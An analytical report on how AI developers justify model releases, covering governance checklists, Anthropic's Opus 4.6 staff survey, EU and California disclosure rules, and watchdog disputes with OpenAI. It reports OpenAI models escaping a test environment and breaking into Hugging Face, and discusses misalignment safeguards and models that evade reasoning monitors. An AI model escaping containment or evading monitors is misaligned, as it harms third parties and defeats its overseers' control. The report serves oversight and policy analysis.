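| A board committee overseeing risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| All governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 12% | 21% |

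Most companies explained how they make the decision much better than they explained who could challenge it. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their decision procedures, but seven scored 10% or less for having someone to challenge management. OpenAI scored 50% for its advisory group, losing marks partly because leaders can decide without it. Anthropic had no permanent group to challenge management, and the researchers could not tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them.

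Like other checklists, this one rewards disclosure, so a company with strong but undocumented checks would score badly. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was assessed. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance.

The results still suggest that companies could improve their governance without waiting for better science. A framework combining the best governance commitments from all 12 companies would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would yield only 39%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but nobody yet has a good way to measure some of the dangers of AI.

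### What the public learns about a particular decision

OpenAI usually publishes its advisory group's recommendation in a sentence or two. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, it gave the group's finding and some of the reasons, but did not report a vote or any disagreement. Anthropic named the decision-makers for Opus 4.6 and explained much of their reasoning, but its account of the process did not describe the stress-testing team's criticisms. Google publishes its judgements on whether models have reached its thresholds, along with much of the evidence. Amazon promises documentation for its models, but its framework gives little detail about what risk information that documentation will include.

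Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had caused delays at other times. OpenAI had not published this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the testimony and called it encouraging, but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee intervened.

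Kolter also testified that the company had not resisted. This is some evidence that the committee can do more than approve what management wants. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board.

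### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave an unusually full account of its judgement on whether Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. It scored 0.61 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have counted as strong evidence that it was below the threshold. On another test, it used experimental supporting software to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster.

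Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether better tools and supporting software could, within three months and with a probability of more than 50%, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. These were the first answers:

| Answer | Number of staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with these improvements | 3 |
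| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who thought replacement was likely or already possible. Several had given other answers that did not fit this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic when they reconsidered. It summarised the result by saying that none of the 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

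That summary was inaccurate. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question. The other 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

### How strong was this evidence?

Staff opinion is relevant here because the threshold is about replacing Anthropic's own researchers, and the people who work with them know what the job requires. They also gave specific reasons for doubt, including that the model struggled to revise its plans when it got new information and lost track of context in large codebases. Anthropic had separately found real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

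The worst problem was the answer options. The lowest probability staff could give was "<50%", so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as 16 who thought it was 1%. If being wrong would cause great harm, a 40% chance is far too high to rule out. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The follow-up could also lower the estimate but not raise it. Anthropic described following up only with the five. If they had misunderstood the question or not thought about it enough, some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" might have too. METR worried that staff might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

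Staff could also have guessed from the survey which answer Anthropic expected. Anthropic told them that their answers would be a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and it put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem. Based on its own trials with programmers, it was more concerned that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

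A larger survey would help less than better questions. So few people answered the first survey that, if they were a random sample, the share of similar staff who would say "likely" or "already possible" could be from about 11% to 59%. Asking 200 people would narrow that range, but it would not fix the answer options or help if most of them misjudged the model in the same way.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would put the model over the threshold. It wrote that it would expect "many" from staff in most or all areas of its work. So an outsider could not tell whether the decision would have changed if all five people had kept to their first answers.

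Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for reaching that decision had broken down. Mowshowitz argued that if a model passes every test for a property, the company should either presume the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. This is a good objection to replacing inadequate tests with general impressions, though Opus 4.6 hadn't quite passed every test. In a task to write a compiler, for example, it passed 66% of the harder checks, short of the 90% threshold. Passing rule-out tests also doesn't prove that a model has the property, so asking for more evidence was reasonable, but the evidence Anthropic collected was too weak to support its conclusion.

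The weak evidence mattered less because Anthropic had prepared for a mistake. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already committed to making this case in a report for models more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments". It published the report on 10 February, shortly after launch, so readers could not check the argument before the release.

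### What a justification needs to cover

Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold answers only part of the question the decision-makers face. Ziosi and colleagues explain in their April 2026 review of open problems that other safety-critical industries often require a company to show, before it releases a product, that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further. The staff survey could not show this because it covered the model's abilities, not what else Anthropic could have done to make the model safer.

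Decision-makers also have to combine different kinds of risk. A new model might pose less biological risk than its predecessor but more hacking risk. Some established methods let an improvement in one area make up for a loss in another, but it is unclear whether AI developers should do the same, or whether one unacceptable risk should by itself stop a release. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly deal with each risk separately and often leave the overall judgement implicit.

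Safety cases could make that judgement easier to follow, but the review warns against relying on them too much. Engineers developed them for mature technologies with well-understood hazards, and they can't address dangers nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use models internally than about how they decide to release them. The review classes this as a failure to put accepted principles into practice, which developers could begin to fix without new research.

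### Should the discussion stay private?

Companies have good reasons not to publish a full record of their meetings. Advisers may speak less freely if they expect a newspaper or a court to quote them. The security and commercial reasons for withholding test details apply to these records too. Publishing every objection could also encourage executives to choose advisers who rarely object.

Privacy protects staff from outsiders but not from their managers, which weakens the argument that it encourages candour. METR worried that people might give safer-sounding answers to the survey when someone from their own company questioned them. An anonymous count of how many staff disagreed could make it easier for them to object.

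Security and commercial secrecy are good reasons to leave out details, but not the whole discussion. A company could publish a page stating what the advisers recommended, whether the leadership followed their advice, the strongest objection in general terms, and why it did not prevail. Kolter's testimony that the board committee had asked for two delays disclosed nothing useful to an attacker, so OpenAI could have published that number without waiting for a trial.

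Other institutions publish their disagreements in stages. On the day of an interest rate decision, the US Federal Reserve names the members who voted against it. It publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. An AI developer could similarly delay publishing sensitive details, but it would need to publish the main reasons for its decision immediately for them to be useful while people are using the model.

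A published record of advisers' objections and approvals would be more useful over many releases than for any single one. One objection would not prove that a release was wrong, though journalists might treat it as proof, and unanimous approval might only mean that everyone relied on the same bad test. If advisers raised no objections to 20 models in a row, outsiders could ask whether the models were really that safe or the advisers were not independent enough. They could also ask what purpose the advisers served if leaders often overruled them.

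OpenAI already writes down some of what such a summary would need. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Outsiders who knew those conditions would know what to watch for after a release. OpenAI commits to publishing details of its risk assessments but does not specifically promise to publish the conditions.

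## Does the law require developers to give reasons for a release?

A developer that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agrees to tell a regulator why it considers a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI has made a commitment that closely follows a rule in the Code: to record the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification may fail.

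California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but not their reasons for releasing the model, so readers may have to guess at those reasons. The European regulator does receive developers' reasons, though the public may never see them.

### Deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable

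The Code's safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Under Commitment 4, signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

Under Measure 4.1, the company has to divide each main risk into tiers, which work much like the capability thresholds in a safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to add a higher one. Under Measure 1.1, the company also has to estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached.

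It is debatable how measurable the companies' existing thresholds are. For example, OpenAI could run a trial to measure how much a model helps novices, but it would still have to decide how much help counts as "meaningful".

The company must also explain why using its tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable, but it chooses the acceptable level itself because the Code sets no maximum. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, which the company can give in words such as "moderate". A signatory could follow that rule and still leave the regulator with little idea of how likely a model is to be over a threshold.

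The company must finalise these criteria at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. That stops it from inventing them after release, though it may already have most of its test results when it finalises the criteria. If it changes the criteria later, it has to record how and why.

### The safety margin

When a signatory applies its criteria, it must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or users get round the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

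The outcome can depend on the size of the margin. In Anthropic's uplift trial, Claude Opus 4 had an uplift factor of about 2.5, against a limit of 2.8. A 5% margin would have lowered the limit to 2.66, still above the model's result, but a 20% margin would have lowered it to 2.24, which the model would have exceeded.

The margin is the Code's nearest equivalent to the "cannot rule out" rule, since doubt about the evidence counts against the model under both. But a signatory decides how much doubt to allow for, which gives it more freedom than Anthropic had under its old policy.

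If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, Measure 4.2 requires the company to make them acceptable before going ahead. As needed, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The same test applies to developing the model and using it inside the company.

### Reasons for proceeding

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.2, which has the heading "Reasons for proceeding", requires three things in it:

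- A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins.
- The reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
- A description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

Companies explain these parts of a release decision worst in their system cards. A company can't meet the first requirement by stating that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because it has to justify that conclusion.

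Measure 7.3 also requires the company to supply all test results that matter for understanding the risks. The company must explain how it ran and scored the tests and how it elicited the model's abilities, and compare the model's scores with human scores where it can. It must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

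A Model Report therefore has to contain the example questions and the full account of elicitation that Reed and colleagues found missing from system cards. It covers falsification conditions only in part. Measure 7.2 requires a company to say what could later undermine the justification, and the company could answer that someone might find a universal jailbreak. That answer doesn't show which test scores would have led the company to a different conclusion when it made the decision. Tiers would fill this gap only if they were precise.

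If one of these conditions comes true, the company has to update the report, and if the update shows that the risk is no longer acceptable, it has to act. This makes the conditions more useful than a general warning about uncertainty, but it also gives the company a reason to list only unlikely ones. A regulator could check for this by comparing the conditions with the weakest points in the company's argument.

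The rule on describing the decision does not specifically cover internal disagreement, so a company could report that a committee approved the release without mentioning that two members objected. But Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of its "key decisions" and show them to the regulator on request. The regulator could therefore ask about events like the two delays that Zico Kolter described in court.

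### Who sees the report?

The Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. Under Measure 7.7, the company must provide it by the day the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security laws require.

If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, and that report must include its reasons for proceeding. The regulator can therefore have the company's reasons up to three weeks before it has all the test results. The public usually gets plenty of test scores but little of the reasoning.

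Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary has to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but the Measure doesn't mention the justification, the conditions under which it would fail, or how the company decided. It also sets no publication date, and it exempts models that are about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or safer.

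A company is free to publish more. Measure 7.7 allows it to give the AI Office access through a public link, so one document could serve both the Office and the public.

Measure 3.5 may help outsiders more than the summary does. Under it, signatories give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for models no riskier than earlier ones. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's October review. Evaluators with this access could test the developer's claims about a model and publish what they found, but they still would not see the developer's reasons for releasing it.

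### What signing the Code means

The Code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

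None of those four duties expressly requires a developer to give reasons for a release. The detailed requirement to do so comes from the Code, so a company that has not signed it could try to satisfy Article 55 with a different kind of document. Adherence to the Code also "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could write a complete Model Report and still break the law if it had not reduced the risks enough.

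In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. xAI signed this chapter but not the rest of the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Can the AI Office check the reasons?

The legal duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to correct problems and impose fines, as Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and that the office can restrict a model's access to the market.

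The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These powers matter for reconstructing a release decision because the office, unlike the public, can ask a follow-up question when a justification is vague.

It is less clear whether the office has enough people to do this. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. If ten providers each released a new model every two months, they would send the office 60 reports a year, not counting updates.

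The office also depends on companies to tell it what has happened. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

### What California requires

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

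Under section 22757.12(a), a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, and how it reviews assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The developer sets its own thresholds. Unlike the Code, the statute does not forbid releasing a model with unacceptable risks, but a developer that promises in its framework not to release such a model must keep that promise.

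The company must also publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified model. Section 22757.12(c) requires the report to summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps it took to meet its framework's requirements for the model.

A system card can serve as the transparency report. Releasing a model only to selected customers also counts as deploying it, so a restricted launch like that of Claude Mythos Preview would seem to need a report too. Use by the company's own staff doesn't require one. For internal use, the company instead sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these confidential summaries through a records request.

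SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some of what companies test for. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight". That wording might exclude an attack in which a hacker used a model as a tool and directed each step. OpenAI and Google both assess the help their models could give human attackers, but SB 53 probably does not require them to publish anything about it.

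### Results, but not reasons

In its transparency report, a company has to summarise what it assessed and found, but it does not have to give reasons for the release. It does not have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, or say what would change its mind or who made the decision.

The legislature did require reasons elsewhere in the same section. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. If it redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. The section has no such requirement for releasing a model, which is good evidence that the legislature left it out deliberately.

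SB 53 can make reasons compulsory indirectly, because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company's framework includes a promise to publish its reasoning, like those OpenAI and Anthropic have made, the company could be penalized for breaking it. But the company can remove the promise by changing the framework. It has 30 days to publish the change, so it might release a model before anyone outside the company knew the promise had been removed.

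The ban on false statements gives readers some reason to trust what companies do publish. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about whether it follows its framework. The ban doesn't cover statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake in a table of scores would probably not break the law.

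The ban may discourage companies from explaining their decisions, because a company that publishes ten pages of reasoning makes many more statements that someone could call misleading than one that publishes only the required summaries. The good-faith exception should reduce this worry for a company that believes what it writes, but a lawyer might still advise it to write less.

SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Companies must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send it to California. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, gets the full Model Report automatically.

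Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million each. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% of turnover is $300 million, so the largest EU fine would be 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over documents, which could worry it more than the money. (A watchdog has already accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.)

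### A model released under "cannot rule out"

The duties are easier to follow with an invented company than with a real example, such as Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose a company has signed the Code's safety chapter and is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full. Its tests can't rule out that its new model could give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company adds filters and account monitoring, then releases the model in Europe and California on the same day.

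Under the EU rules, the company first compares the model with its tiers, including the safety margin. The margin exists to cover this sort of doubt, so the company would struggle to argue that the model is safely below the tier. It can treat the tier as reached and apply the planned safeguards without finding out whether the model has the capability.

The developer has to justify the remaining risk in the Model Report. If it writes only "cannot rule out", the AI Office won't know whether the developer's case relies entirely on the safeguards or also on the model probably being harmless.

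The report's list of conditions that would undermine the company's justification should help the AI Office tell whether the company relies only on its safeguards or also on the model probably being harmless. If it relies only on safeguards, the main condition is that someone finds a way around them. If it relies on both, a larger trial showing that novices benefit from the model would also undermine the justification, so a report that listed only jailbreaks would be incomplete.

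For California, the company can write much less. It could publish a short summary saying that it tested the model for help with biological weapons, could not rule the capability out, used two outside testers, and applied the safeguards its framework requires. That would arguably cover all four items without explaining why the safeguards were good enough. The company could not write that it had ruled the capability out, since a false claim about the central finding would be hard to defend as reasonable.

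| What the company explains | To the EU's AI Office | To the public under the EU Code | To the public under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | High-level description, if a summary is necessary | Summary |
| That it could not rule the capability out | Yes | Probably, as part of the results | Yes, as a result |
| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations | High-level description, if a summary is necessary | Summary of steps taken under the framework |
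| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Detailed justification | Not specifically required | Not required, unless its framework promises this |
| What would undermine that justification | Yes | Not specifically required | Not required |
| How it made the decision | Yes | Not specifically required | Only its general approach, in the framework |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish more than the invented Californian summary contains. SB 53 matters more for companies that disclose little, and one reason the legislature gave for passing it was that reporting was inconsistent between developers. Outsiders who want to know the reasons for a release still depend on what each company chooses to add to the required disclosures.

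### Trust, but how much verification?

The case for California's lighter approach is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53. They say that acting early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

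So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The statute lets the Attorney General sue, requires companies to report serious incidents, and protects employees who report violations. But it gives no state body a specific power to test a model or to demand the full assessment behind a published summary, both of which the AI Office can do. Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step, and that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

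They also treat the proper level of detail in a company's framework as an open question, a year after the law passed. For release decisions this may be the most important choice California still has to make. If a framework promises only to "consider" test results, the company can comply whatever it decides. If it promises to publish the reasons for each release, the Attorney General has something definite to enforce. (One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, so some of them now have a direct interest in how the law works.)

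California may soon add more checks. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one law setting up a system of independent organisations to verify AI safety and another creating a register of AI auditors. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a press release of 18 November, he also presented expert recommendations for state baseline standards, independent testing from training through to deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The recommendations, which are not law, would let someone other than the developer check whether a model was ready, but those in the press release do not include a duty to publish the reasons for releasing it.

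### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments brought it closer to California's law. The act has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Depending on how far that power extends, New York might be able to ask developers for fuller explanations without passing another law.

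## What happened when watchdogs said a release broke the developer's own rules?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a release that breaks a developer's framework may also break the law. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of such violations in February and September 2026. Between the two complaints, OpenAI's models attacked another company, and experts asked whether the models had already reached OpenAI's highest danger threshold. California sued OpenAI in November.

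### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as High in cybersecurity because it had passed all three rule-out tests. Within five days, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had left out a protection that OpenAI's own framework requires for such models (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The missing protection was against misalignment, the danger that the model acts against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for models at the High level in cybersecurity if the company uses them internally on a large scale.

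In the model's system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

The main facts came from OpenAI's card, so the argument was mostly about what the rule meant. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use, though it thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment.

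OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework's table lists risks in one column and the safeguards against them in another. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI describes a model that could get past the company's own controls. A reader could infer that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't pose this risk and doesn't need the safeguards.

But the safeguards column has no such condition. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to argue that it is protected against a misaligned model. That suggests OpenAI should have demonstrated the lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, and could not use it as a reason to skip the report. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, although the text does not entirely rule out OpenAI's.

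Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the documents ambiguous. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case, neither did Mowshowitz or the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. This is a good objection whichever reading is right, because a rule can't restrain a launch if the company can reinterpret it on launch day.

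OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Does "treated as High" carry every duty of "is High"?

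OpenAI's defence depends on a second judgement, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the published evidence for that judgement was weak. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for this ability. It also described the model's hacking results there as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that US government testers had seen the model still making progress after tens of hours.

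The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole attacks. A model that could do so would have much of what the framework calls long-range autonomy, which it defines using a cyberattack as the example. The definition also includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, which OpenAI's hacking tests did not measure, but OpenAI did not raise this when it explained its reading of the rule.

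OpenAI handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. It added safeguards because it could not show that the model was below High, but it left out the misalignment safeguards even though it had no robust way to show that the model lacked autonomy.

The framework does not directly address whether a precautionary designation triggers every duty. Its strictest duties apply to models that "reach" a threshold. If a model only "appears likely to cross" one, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", though it could have argued that everything it did was voluntary. Its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, also describes the additional safeguards as a requirement of the framework. It is therefore hard to see why only some of the safeguards for High should apply.

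More generally, developers have reason to apply all of the safeguards because a model that might be High might pose any of the dangers that come with being High, including the danger of acting against the company. A developer could reasonably decide that one safeguard is justified when the probability is low and another is not. But that is a different policy from treating the model as High, and the developer should say which one it is following. Anthropic's 2024 rule was clearer because it committed the company to acting as though a model had passed the threshold.

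### Had OpenAI's models already reached Critical?

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models might already be Critical. If they were, OpenAI's rule on halting further development applied.

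Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, believed the models were Critical on a plain reading, because they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he also saw room for doubt, because one route to Critical requires a model to produce attacks "of all severity levels", which might mean it has to take control of the deepest part of a computer's operating system.

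The incident better fits the other route, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets by a model that has only a general goal. That route has no severity requirement and does not require success against "many" systems. However, the framework does not define a new strategy or a hardened target, so outsiders might have disagreed even if they had known every detail of the attack.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. OpenAI later concluded that Astra was Critical, but it relied largely on tests of Astra, so that conclusion does not settle whether the models involved in July met the threshold. OpenAI's reason for rating Sol below Critical was that Sol could not carry out a whole attack alone. Sol's part in a real attack casts some doubt on that reason, but outsiders can't tell how much of the work the stronger model did.

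A company has an incentive to avoid a label that would require it to stop work. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. There is no public evidence that such pressure affected OpenAI's judgement, but the possibility is a reason to want a published answer when outsiders ask whether a model is Critical.

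The attack also revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy. If so, even OpenAI's reading of its rules would require the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Johnston asked where those safeguards were.

The monitoring OpenAI announced for Astra in August was much stronger, because it could trigger a security response to interrupt the model's work. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the protections around Sol were good enough before July.

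### The missing risk tiers

The September complaint was about a different document. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI covers four kinds of risk in it and sorts three of them into tiers. The tiers for hacking and weapons are almost the same as the thresholds in the older Preparedness Framework:

| Risk | Tiers in the new framework | Closest threshold in the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's published conclusion for GPT-6 Astra |
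|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Three | Tier 2 is close to High, Tier 3 to Critical | Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Tier 2 is close to High, Tier 3 to Critical, for biology and chemistry | High, for biology and chemistry |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | None, except for self-improvement | No tier; below High in self-improvement |

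The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not given a tier for any of the four risks when it released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices align with the law.

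The missing tier matters little for hacking and weapons, because readers can work it out from the older label. They can't do this for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model in Tier 2 has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI published evidence on these points for Astra, for example that its reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. But without a tier, outsiders don't know what OpenAI concluded from that evidence.

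It is less clear that OpenAI broke a promise. It commits to reviewing the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. It does not expressly promise to publish each tier, and it estimates risks this way only "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI may have assigned a loss-of-control tier and kept it private, which a narrow reading of the document allows. Never having considered the tiers for loss of control would be much harder to defend, but the system cards don't show which happened.

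The Midas Project may have a better argument under SB 53 itself, which requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Fortune (2026) reported that these risks include a model evading human control. California could ask whether the tests in Astra's card amount to such a summary, even if OpenAI never promised to publish the tiers.

Having two frameworks also makes it harder to know which promises the law can enforce. Fortune described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding in February but called the document voluntary in July, after OpenAI had published the new framework. Gallagher reports that Anthropic also wrote a separate, much thinner framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary document may not have broken the law's rule about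 following its framework.

### California sues

On 4 August a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws. California announced its own investigation in September, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances. It doesn't cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still be part of the case, because plaintiffs can use the ban on "unlawful" practices to bring in violations of other laws.

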